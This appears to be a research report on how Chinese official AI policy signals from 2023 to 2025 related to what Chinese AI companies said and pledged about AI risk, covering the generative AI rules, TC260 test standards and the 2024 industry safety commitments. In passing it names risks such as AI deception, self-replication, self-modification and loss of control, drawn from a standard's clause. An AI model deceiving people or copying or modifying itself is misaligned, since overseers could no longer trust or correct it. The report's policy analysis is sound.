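# Official Chinese AI policy signals and what company leaders said about AI risk, 2023–2025

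## What is an official signal in China, and what counts as AI safety talk by a company?

China governs artificial intelligence through Communist Party documents, government regulations and technical standards. Between 2023 and 2025, the bodies that write these texts addressed AI risks more often and more specifically than before. Founders and chief executives of Chinese AI companies also spoke publicly about risk in those years. Some of their statements may have been responses to what the authorities had published. To tell whether they were, one has to know how much weight each official text carried, what it required of a company, and whether the company and the authorities were talking about the same danger.

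In this report, an official signal is a public text or act through which Party or state authorities show what they favour, whether or not it is binding. Room is the range of things a company leader can say about AI risk without expecting political repercussions. Researchers can only infer it from what leaders say, where and when they say it, and what they leave out.

### Authority and binding force

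The Communist Party ranks above the government. Its Central Committee, with about two hundred full members, meets once or twice a year in a plenum. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders, makes decisions between plenums. The State Council is the cabinet, and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, write most of the detailed rules. On AI, texts from lower bodies tend to put more pressure on companies than texts from higher ones.

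| Signal | Authority | What a company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee plenum decision | Highest | Nothing directly; ministries have to turn it into policy |
| Politburo study session | Very high, as a sign of the leaders' priorities | Nothing directly; Party organisations study the published summary |
| State Council and CAC rules | Below Party decisions | Obey them: they are binding |
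| Standards from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Low | Nothing on paper; in practice, measure itself against them |
| Foreign-ministry initiatives | They state China's position abroad and carry little weight as orders at home | Nothing |

A plenum decision carries weight because of how the leaders make it. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, describes a long process of drafting and revision behind closed doors, which ends with the leadership jointly committed to the wording. The 2013 decision took 200 days, by the Party's own account. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng called the mention of AI safety in the July 2024 plenum decision one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. However, the mention did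 not create a rule that companies had to follow.

At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures, the leaders discuss the topic, and the general secretary speaks. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation with commentary from a Washington think tank, treats the choice of topic as a clue to what the leadership thinks important. The session of 25 April 2025 was on AI, and Party organisations then circulated its summary as reading material. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for staff and students, listed it third among twelve compulsory items.

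The rules that directly bind companies come from the State Council and the CAC. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the 2023 rules for public chatbots and similar services, developers have to register and submit a safety self-assessment. TC260's standards are voluntary, but they gain force through this self-assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, says the committee's February 2024 technical document supports the assessment that the Measures require, and Ng says the self-assessments largely follow it. A company could presumably use another standard, but it would then have to persuade the regulator that the standard was good enough.

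This sort of signal is hard to date. The February 2024 document grew into a national standard. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, the authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, the same day as the Politburo session, posted it online on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 November. An executive who praised "safety" that summer could have been referring to either text or to neither.

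Companies also help write the signals. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* names Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Zhipu and Baichuan among the drafters of the February 2024 document, so a firm that later endorses the text may be endorsing its own work. According to Ng, that document advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for biological or chemical weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard, in May 2024, did not specify these risks.

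### How a signal could change what executives say

Officials can reward people for repeating the approved words. Wang explains that Party leaders choose a fixed phrase, a *tifa* (提法), and that cadres then repeat it verbatim to show their support. The Party calls this *biaotai* (表态), roughly "declaring one's position". Anyone who stays silent risks looking like an opponent.

Provincial leaders did this promptly after the April 2025 session. *Directing AI*, a report from Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese-language media, describes special meetings in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong to carry out Xi's instructions. Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang, pledged to "build a new computing power system and accelerate AI+ initiatives", referring to the campaign to spread AI through the economy. Xi had also spoken about risks at the session, but Wang did not mention them in this pledge. One sentence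 from one secretary is weak evidence, but it shows that a speaker can declare loyalty to a text about both growth and risk by repeating only the part about growth.

Chien (2024), in *Variations in Displays of Loyalty Among Officials in the Xi Jinping Era*, a master's thesis on the speeches of 37 provincial Party secretaries, treats *biaotai* as a way to win a superior's approval, and argues that in calm periods only officials outside the leader's faction need to work at it. Company founders are not seeking promotion in the Party, but official attention can bring a company state-backed money and its leaders a hearing with the people who make technology policy, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If an executive repeats a formula to gain these benefits, the words are evidence of what the authorities wanted to hear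 and little else.

An official signal can also lead to someone organizing a joint statement by companies. In early 2025, around the time the start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model, sixteen companies announced domestic safety commitments. Singer and Sheehan find these substantially similar to the commitments that AI companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A joint statement reveals little about any one signatory. It is more informative to look at which companies didn't sign and whether those that did kept their promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments and that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments.

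A signal may make a topic safer for executives to raise. Once the leadership has named a danger in an authoritative text, an executive who raises it can point to that text if anyone objects. This effect matters most for how freely executives can speak, but it is also the hardest to see, because the only evidence is people talking about things they used to avoid. A signal could also have the opposite effect. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts have considerable leeway as long as top-level policy has not settled on a clear opinion. By that reasoning, a clear signal might leave people less room to speak, because there is now a correct thing to say.

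### The policy cycle behind the signals

The consequences a company can expect also depend on the political mood, which has changed several times. In Singer and Sheehan's account, China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020 they pushed investment and regulated little; Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI equity funding jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. From 2020 to late 2022 they cracked down on the technology industry. Regulators suspended Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, late in a year when the economy grew only 3.1 percent, and the authorities then relaxed control so that Chinese companies could catch up. Singer and Sheehan see a crossroads beginning with R1, because technological confidence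 has returned while the economy remains weak, and the two had always moved together since 2017.

Four periods in eight years are weak evidence for a cycle, and an account with two changing causes is easy to fit after the fact. The account seems solid in saying that companies remember 2020–2022, when they learned how badly official displeasure could hurt them. For the years after R1, it supports opposite predictions. Singer and Sheehan see growing official concern about frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which should make the subject safer to raise. They also suspect that companies, which had been fairly free to set their own frontier safety policies, may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unspoken norms. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to surrender their passports.

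### One Chinese word for safety and security

Nearly all these texts use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The national standard on generative AI uses "security" in its own English title. CSET prefers "safety" because, in its view, the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The February 2024 document therefore circulates in English as both *Basic Safety Requirements* and *Basic Security Requirements*. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, uses "safety/security".

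The Chinese word *anquan* can cover more than the English "safety" or "security" suggests. The same document covers biased output, personal data leaks, copyright, and how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. Singer and Sheehan write that before late 2022 "AI safety" in China had largely meant content control. Days after China announced a global action plan on AI governance in July 2025, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI still differ fundamentally. So when a company announces that it has strengthened *anquan*, a translator who writes "safety" can make a report on censorship look like concern about dangerous AI. Translating it as "security" can just as easily make a passage on uncontrollable AI sound like it is about cybersecurity.

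Names also change in translation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the body that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The body's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first.

Wang rejects word counts as a measure of priority and argues that a phrase gets its weight from who launched it, how widely Party leaders accept it and where it stands in major documents. Some analysts used such a count to infer that *anquan* had become a higher priority, because it appears 91 times in the report to the 2022 Party Congress and 54 times in the one before. For company statements, it is safer to ask which danger the speaker describes than to count the word.

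### Four kinds of risk language

- Compliance with rules. AntTech's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security*, a company text about the February 2024 document, credits Ant Group with a key role in developing and implementing it.
- Present harms, such as fraud or false content. The news platform Jinri Toutiao, which belongs to ByteDance, reported in February 2025 that it had blocked over 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items, a figure that ChinAI relays from a government think tank's study.
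- Severe misuse, such as weapons or cyberattack. A remark belongs here even when the speaker plays the danger down. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University professor and chief scientist of the company RealAI, dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, as Logogram recounts.
- Loss of control (失控), meaning AI systems that act in ways people can no longer direct or stop, or human extinction. The same Zhang told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

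Zhang was describing how hard neural networks were to control at the time, which is less dramatic than his sentence sounds. His company sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a reason to stress the problem. He also said it before any of the official signals of 2023–2025.

### The companies, and the claim to test

The companies that matter most here, with the leaders who usually speak for them, are these:

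- among the large technology groups, Alibaba (Eddie Wu, Joe Tsai), Baidu (Robin Li), Tencent (Pony Ma), ByteDance (Liang Rubo) and Huawei (Ren Zhengfei);
- among older specialist firms, SenseTime (Xu Li), iFlytek (Liu Qingfeng) and the security company 360 (Zhou Hongyi);
- among start-ups that build large models, DeepSeek (Liang Wenfeng), Zhipu (Zhang Peng, Tang Jie), Moonshot AI (Yang Zhilin), MiniMax (Yan Junjie) and Baichuan (Wang Xiaochuan).

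The claim is that official signals between 2023 and 2025 gave company leaders more freedom to talk about AI risk, and that they used it.

The claim that official signals gave company leaders room to talk about AI risk would be doubtful if they had spoken just as freely about severe misuse or loss of control before the signals. Zhang's remark is one early case, though he is a professor with a company title, not a chief executive. The claim would also be weaker if such talk clustered around foreign summits, the release of stronger models or sales drives abroad, with no visible relation to the dates of the signals. It would be weaker too if the signals produced only compliance language, since a company needs no extra room to say that it obeys the rules. The strongest evidence for the claim would be a founder who, soon after a signal, tells a Chinese audience in his own words about a danger that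 officials have only just begun to name. The audience matters because, as Logogram argues about the scientists, remarks made in Chinese at domestic events and not promoted abroad are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners.

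## What did companies say about safety after the 2023 rules on generative AI?

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI and invited comments. A month earlier, Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users. In July the CAC and six other government bodies issued a milder final text, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. TC260 then turned the Measures into numerical tests. Much of what companies published about safety over the next two years follows those tests closely. It is less clear whether companies would have written about other dangers without the tests.

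### What the regulators gave up

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate". Providers also had to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Language models get facts wrong, and nobody can check every page of a training set drawn from much of the internet. Singer and Sheehan call the standard effectively impossible to meet. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) replaced most of the guarantees with requirements to make an effort.

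| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Not clearly exempt | Exempt, as long as the public cannot use the service |
| Who needs a security assessment | Every provider of a public service | Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Providers take "effective measures" to make them more accurate and reliable |
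| Training data | Providers guarantee its quality | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and tell the authorities; no deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | Sign a service agreement when they register |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fixed sum |

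The comment period closed on 10 May. Industry participants and legal experts also made their views public, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, and large companies, Baidu in particular, quietly lobbied for similar ones. Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented and find many of the experts' suggestions in the final text. Because Baidu lobbied in private, anything it said publicly about safety that spring shows only part of its position.

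The concessions were mostly about what was technically feasible. Regulators kept both the duty to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" (the Party's official list of national, social and personal values) and the ban on content such as calls to overturn the socialist system. They also added a requirement that providers report any illegal content or lawbreaking users they find to the authorities. Neither version mentions weapons or loss of control. The draft required providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, but the final text has only a general clause on illegal activities.

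In late April 2023, while the comment period was still open, the Politburo concluded at a quarterly meeting on the economy that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and also "take risk prevention into account", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks, or simply general-purpose AI. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates it as "general AI" and reads the statement as a shift, since the 2017 national AI plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems. The statement has more authority than anything the CAC can issue, but it puts development first and doesn't specify the risk.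 A company leader who repeated it could have meant censorship, fraud or human extinction. The statement may have helped those who wanted softer rules, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

The signatures on the final text also suggest that growth had become more important. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan say the order of signatures is one measure of influence in China's bureaucracy, with consequences for budgets and careers. The science ministry, which had led AI policy in 2017, signed fourth. The NDRC was also promoting reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Companies could infer that a ministry with an interest in growth now had a say in how the CAC regulated them, and that arguing for development was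 safe. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a common phrase in Party circles that makes security (*anquan*) a reason for fewer rules.

### From the rules to a list of tests

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly four steps:

1. It works out whether its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. If so, it needs a security assessment and has to file its algorithm with the authorities. A general chatbot could hardly avoid this.
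2. It builds a keyword list and several banks of test questions.
3. It tests its training data and its model, or hires an outside agency to do so, and marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".
4. If it did the work itself, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report. The company then submits the report with its filing.

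The legal representative, who answers for the company under the law, is often its founder or chief executive. A leader may therefore have signed a long safety report without ever discussing it in public.

TC260's Basic Safety Requirements of 29 February 2024 set the size of the tests and the pass marks. These are the figures in the translation by CSET:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
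|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 percent free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90 percent free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
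| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | The model refuses at most 5 percent |

The provider checks the model's answers by hand, with keywords and with a classifier, a second model trained to spot forbidden content. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. The questions the model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model cannot pass by declining to talk about China.

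Of the 31 listed risks, eight are mainly political or public-order offences, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of personal rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The 90 percent pass mark applies to all of them together. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on one risk, the minimum for each political or discrimination risk, a model could get all 50 wrong and still score about 97.5 percent, provided it made no other mistakes. Readers can therefore learn little about any single risk from a company's announcement that it has passed.

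The 31 risks do not include severe misuse or loss of control. Those dangers appear only in the clause Ng pointed out, which covers deception, self-replication, self-modification, malware and weapons. A Chinese technical standard therefore mentioned frontier AI risks by February 2024, five months before the Third Plenum. But the clause is in Chapter 4, and the safety assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so providers do not have to test for these dangers, gather evidence on them or mention them in their reports. *The State of AI Safety in China*, by the Concordia AI researchers Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), likewise found no concrete measures attached to the clause.

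TC260 dropped the clause from the draft national standard and did not restore it in the final version, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The committee wrote about such dangers in its separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not part of the filing procedure.

Companies also helped draft the final standard. According to the list of drafters in CSET's translation, DeepSeek and 360 joined, while Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime dropped out. The list does not show who argued for what, or whether companies wanted the clause removed. The clause placed no burden on companies, so they had little reason to oppose it unless they feared that tests would follow.

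The authorities registered the first services, Baidu's Ernie Bot, Zhipu's ChatGLM and ByteDance's Skylark, on 31 August 2023, half a year before the final tests. Singer and Sheehan count 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and describe the pace as accelerating. But the 2023 figure covers only the four and a half months after the Measures took effect, so the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20. By the end of 2024, about 300 services had gone through the procedure, and their staff had learned what officials meant by *anquan*. Special CAC teams also audited companies, focusing on whether models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

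### What the companies wrote

On 17 April 2025 Alibaba published an unusually detailed chapter on safety, part of a seven-part report on large language models. Its co-author was the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry. The institute is also listed first among the drafters of TC260's tests, so it is unsurprising that most of the chapter's measures that AI Safety in China summarises resemble those tests.

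Alibaba fine-tunes its models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, using data tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. TC260 requires fine-tuning to correct safety problems. It also requires detailed rulebooks for annotators, the people who label training data. Alibaba provides these rulebooks and also logs annotators' activity for traceability.

Alibaba keeps a library of pre-approved answers to common questions and screens all other questions and answers for harmful or non-compliant content. TC260 requires providers to check what users type and to guide the model towards "positive" content. Alibaba uses Constitutional AI for a similar purpose. This technique, developed by the American company Anthropic, has a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Alibaba's principles are safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance. Alibaba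 also claims to have improved on a filter from Meta by raising fewer false alarms, which would presumably help a model stay under the 5 percent limit on wrongful refusals.

Alibaba's channels for reporting harmful content match a duty in the Measures. The company's risk matrix, which assigns more oversight to more sensitive uses, fits the Measures' principle of graded management. Systems count as "high risk" if they could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability.

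The chapter goes beyond the tests in two places. First, it describes red teaming, in which developers attack their own model to find its weaknesses. Alibaba built a platform called Moyu that simulates real deployments, and a tool called RedChain that automatically generates attacks in several languages and media and over several rounds of conversation. TC260's question banks can be far simpler. Second, the chapter suggests that licences for open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than ordinary software licences, depending on what the model can do. No rule required such limits, and they could apply to Alibaba's own open models.

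Both additions use methods that go beyond the rules, but they address hardly any additional dangers. The newsletter concludes that Alibaba's practices mostly serve compliance with Chinese rules and standards, and it finds no discussion of catastrophic risks. The chapter appeared eight days before the Politburo session on AI, so it cannot have been a response to that session.

Some companies had written about frontier risk earlier. Reports by Alibaba in December 2023 and Tencent in January 2024 discussed frontier safety at length. Tencent's report devoted a chapter to value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human values. It also noted how much OpenAI was spending on "superalignment", OpenAI's project to control AI systems smarter than people. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese lab. In April 2024 Baidu's security team published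 an article on red teaming that cited the Chinese rules and dealt mainly with content. The article also described how testers had probed OpenAI's GPT-4 for disinformation and biological misuse.

The start-ups wrote less about safety. Zhipu's paper on how it trained ChatGLM with human feedback defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial content. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said he was working on superalignment, but by May 2024 the company had published no research on it. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named aligning the model with human values as the ultimate aim and reported no safety benchmark results.

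Claims about effort are harder to assess. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president of Ant Group, said that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff working on its large models dealt with ethics. Nobody outside the company can check the figure, and "ethics" could include people who write test questions for the regulator. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Zhipu and SenseTime contributed to a joint report on responsible generative AI, the World Internet Conference's *发展负责任的生成式人工智能* (2023), but so many organisations took part that it is weak evidence of what any one company thinks.

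### A safe vocabulary or a narrow one

The rules may have helped companies talk about risk. An engineer who writes about red teaming and cites a national standard is doing what the regulator wants, and can also mention biological misuse. Baidu's article looks like an example. The rules may also have defined "safety" as content control and crowded out everything else. Staff who update a list of 10,000 keywords every week may have little time to study whether a model deceives people, and nobody in the filing procedure will ask them about it.

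The second argument fits more of the texts, but it probably overstates the effect of the rules. AI safety was already treated as content control before the Measures. Content tests also cannot explain why DeepSeek did not discuss other risks, since its paper reported no content tests. Alibaba and Tencent wrote at length about frontier safety while the Measures were in force.

These texts offer little support for the claim that official signals gave company leaders more freedom to speak. Most come from technical teams, and their compliance language did not depend on that freedom. Where Tencent and Baidu went beyond compliance, they drew on OpenAI's work. They did not cite the long-term risk clause, which would have been an obvious Chinese source, at least for Baidu, which had helped to draft it and wrote two months after it appeared.

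Ng argues that regulators could use the filing procedure to address frontier risks, for example by making developers assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a change would help test how closely companies' safety publications follow the filing requirements. If companies began to write about weapons within a few months, it would be much more likely that the content tests explain their earlier silence.

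## What did the Third Plenum of 2024 call for, and what did companies then promise?

The tests described above came from a standards committee. In July 2024 the Central Committee, which outranks every regulator, addressed AI safety at its Third Plenum, a meeting held roughly once every five years to set domestic policy. Five months later, seventeen companies signed a joint list of AI safety promises. This timing is consistent with the claim that official signals encouraged companies to talk about risk, but the companies also had other reasons to sign.

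### One clause in item 51

Item 51 of the plenum's sixty-item decision ends with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity and to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (official English translation). The item is in the part on national security and also covers disaster relief, accidents at work, food and drug safety, and biosafety. This placement suggests that the leaders were thinking of more than chatbots' political answers, because officials who deal with epidemics or contaminated food try to prevent events that can harm many people at once. However, the AI clause directly follows the one on cybersecurity, which the CAC was already policing.

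The clause does not specify the risks, the responsible department or a date. The decision's last item requires officials to set timelines and choose a department for each reform, so the leaders left these questions to the bureaucracy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, translate the clause as "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds closer to binding rules than "oversight" does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, notes that the official translators chose "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had "security". That choice may show how Beijing wanted foreigners to read the clause, but it is weak evidence of what a Chinese executive would have understood by the original word, *anquan*.

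Official explanations did not settle which AI risks the plenum meant. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A Party study guide, summarised by Concordia AI, warned against sacrificing safety for development and urged officials to prevent problems in advance. A senior official in Jiangsu province made the clearest reference to frontier risk. Writing in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, he called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. A provincial official's article has much less authority than the explainer, but its publication there suggests that his reading was at least acceptable. A company leader could therefore have cited the plenum to support almost any worry about AI, from unemployment to loss of control.

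### A priority without a regulator

Concordia AI concluded that the plenum had made AI safety a national priority, and expected the authorities to carry out the clause in some form. A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the security services, took a similar view in a December 2024 essay, calling AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years" because of the plenum. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay recommended preventing the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also treated developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk, and did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

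Singer, Elmgren and Guest are more cautious. They call the clause the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety yet, but note that it did not specify the risks. Some observers expected a national AI safety institute to follow, like the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain and the United States. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent such an institute, but months passed without an official announcement. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025. AI Frontiers called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". It had no staff or budget of its own.

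The clause had more effect on emergency planning. A revised National Emergency Response Plan, released on 25 February 2025, listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The next month's Government Work Report, the cabinet's annual statement of priorities, did not address AI safety. The legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Concordia AI thinks the emergency plan and similar documents could lead to more concrete measures. They may, but eight months after the plenum, no new body had the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

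The country's highest political authority had endorsed AI safety without creating any new duties for companies. If executives had been keeping quiet about risk mainly because they feared political trouble, the months after the plenum would have been a good time to start talking about it.

### Seventeen signatures

On 24 December 2024 the companies instead made a joint statement. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry. China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories under their registered names. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Under their more familiar names, the signatories were:

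- Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine;
- the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older specialist firms SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and 360;
- two state-owned telecoms businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

That makes seventeen, which is the right number for the Chinese text, although Singer and Sheehan give sixteen. An earlier article, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), probably explains the difference. Singer first writes that DeepSeek joined sixteen other companies, which gives seventeen. He then counts sixteen "new" companies, presumably because Zhipu had already signed the international commitments in Seoul.

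It is hard to show that the plenum caused the pledge. The companies did not mention the plenum. Their promise to use "high-level safety and security measures to support high-quality development" resembles the plenum decision, which also links security with high-quality development, but Party documents pair the two so often that the resemblance is weak evidence. The AIIA had also published a similar draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019, which already included the phrase "secure/safe and controllable" (New America, *Translation*, 2019).

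That earlier pledge gave companies a practical reason to join the new one. Singer writes that the AIIA's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Even without the plenum, a company that remembered this could have seen the 2024 pledge as an early version of future rules, and signing as a way to influence them. The Seoul commitments, which the 2024 pledge resembles, also came out two months before the plenum.

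### What they promised

| Promise | What a company undertakes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Appoint a responsible leader and a specialist team; set "realistic safety risk baselines"; take appropriate precautions with open-source models | What the baselines are, and what counts as appropriate |
| Testing | Have experts red-team a model before each release or update | Which dangers to test for |
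| Data | Look for poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and restrict access to it | How to prove that the protection works |
| Infrastructure | Simulate break-ins regularly; prepare for security incidents | Whom to tell about an incident |
| Transparency | Publish models' abilities, limits and risks, and the company's safety measures | How much detail to give |
| Frontier research | Study the risks of agents and robots, and share the findings | How much research to do |

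The promises about data and infrastructure are the most concrete, but they mostly cover ordinary cybersecurity measures, many of which a company would need anyway to protect its customers' data.

The red-teaming promise in the Chinese commitments is weaker than it may sound. It does not name any severe threats, although Singer writes that both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments involve red teaming for them. It gives priority to a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could arguably keep the promise by testing whether its model gives sound medical advice, without checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

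The line on open-source models could matter a great deal, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish models that anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or fix every one. Singer notes that the Seoul commitments have no equivalent. But "appropriate safety measures" could mean anything from a warning in the documentation to withholding a model.

The text comes closest to addressing loss of control in the promise on research, where the companies say they will assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The text does not mention weapons or the use of AI for cyberattacks. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, CAICT discussed loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in reports that September and December, so the organisers could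 have asked the companies to address these risks by name. Either they chose not to, or the companies would not have agreed.

### The missing threshold

The biggest omission is a threshold, a level of danger beyond which a company will not release a model. In Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The Chinese "risk baselines" could in principle serve as thresholds, but each company sets its own, and the text does not specify what should happen when a model fails to meet one.

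Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but it does not mean that every signatory objected to thresholds. Zhipu had accepted the idea in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined those commitments in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. CAICT was not hostile to the idea either. After the December signing, it encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

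A year later CAICT still seemed to lack a Chinese example of a company setting limits on frontier risk. In its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), it advises developers to set red lines and to decide how much frontier risk they will accept. It illustrates the red lines with Alibaba's compliance points on personal data, content, model safety and intellectual property, but uses OpenAI to illustrate the limits on frontier risk. CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile for their help with the report, so it was in contact with several companies that could have supplied an example.

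### Did the companies keep their promises?

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which data sets they used for evaluation. In July 2025, by CAICT's count, eighteen companies published accounts of their work under the six headings. The number of signatories had risen to twenty-two by January 2026. Voluntary pledges often get less follow-up than this, but the companies were describing their own work to the organisation that had recruited them.

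On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, CAICT and other institutions released a revised text under the name of CnAISDA. CAICT's announcement lists two additions, stronger international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Compared with the December version, the revised text adds a request that companies prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which this report classes as severe misuse. But it also drops the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the only hint of loss of control. CAICT does not explain the removal. It may have been a matter of editing, but it makes the revised text less of a step towards frontier safety than the announcement suggests.

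The two language versions also differ. The Chinese text calls self-discipline a key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English text has "the trust of the international community". The organisers evidently had foreign readers in mind, and anyone who reads only the English version may overestimate how much the companies were addressing an international audience.

AI Frontiers described the revised text as a second round of commitments and said DeepSeek was missing from it. A published reply objects that the text was the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. It adds that DeepSeek and other large companies had just reported on the first commitments.

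The reply is more convincing about DeepSeek's absence. CAICT launched the revised text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research centre under the industry ministry. The announcement lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it is poor evidence that the company refused. The document is a list of seven promises, the first five in nearly the same words as in December, so "work plan" is also not quite right. CAICT's total of eighteen reports fits the reply's account of the July disclosures but does not by itself show what DeepSeek disclosed.

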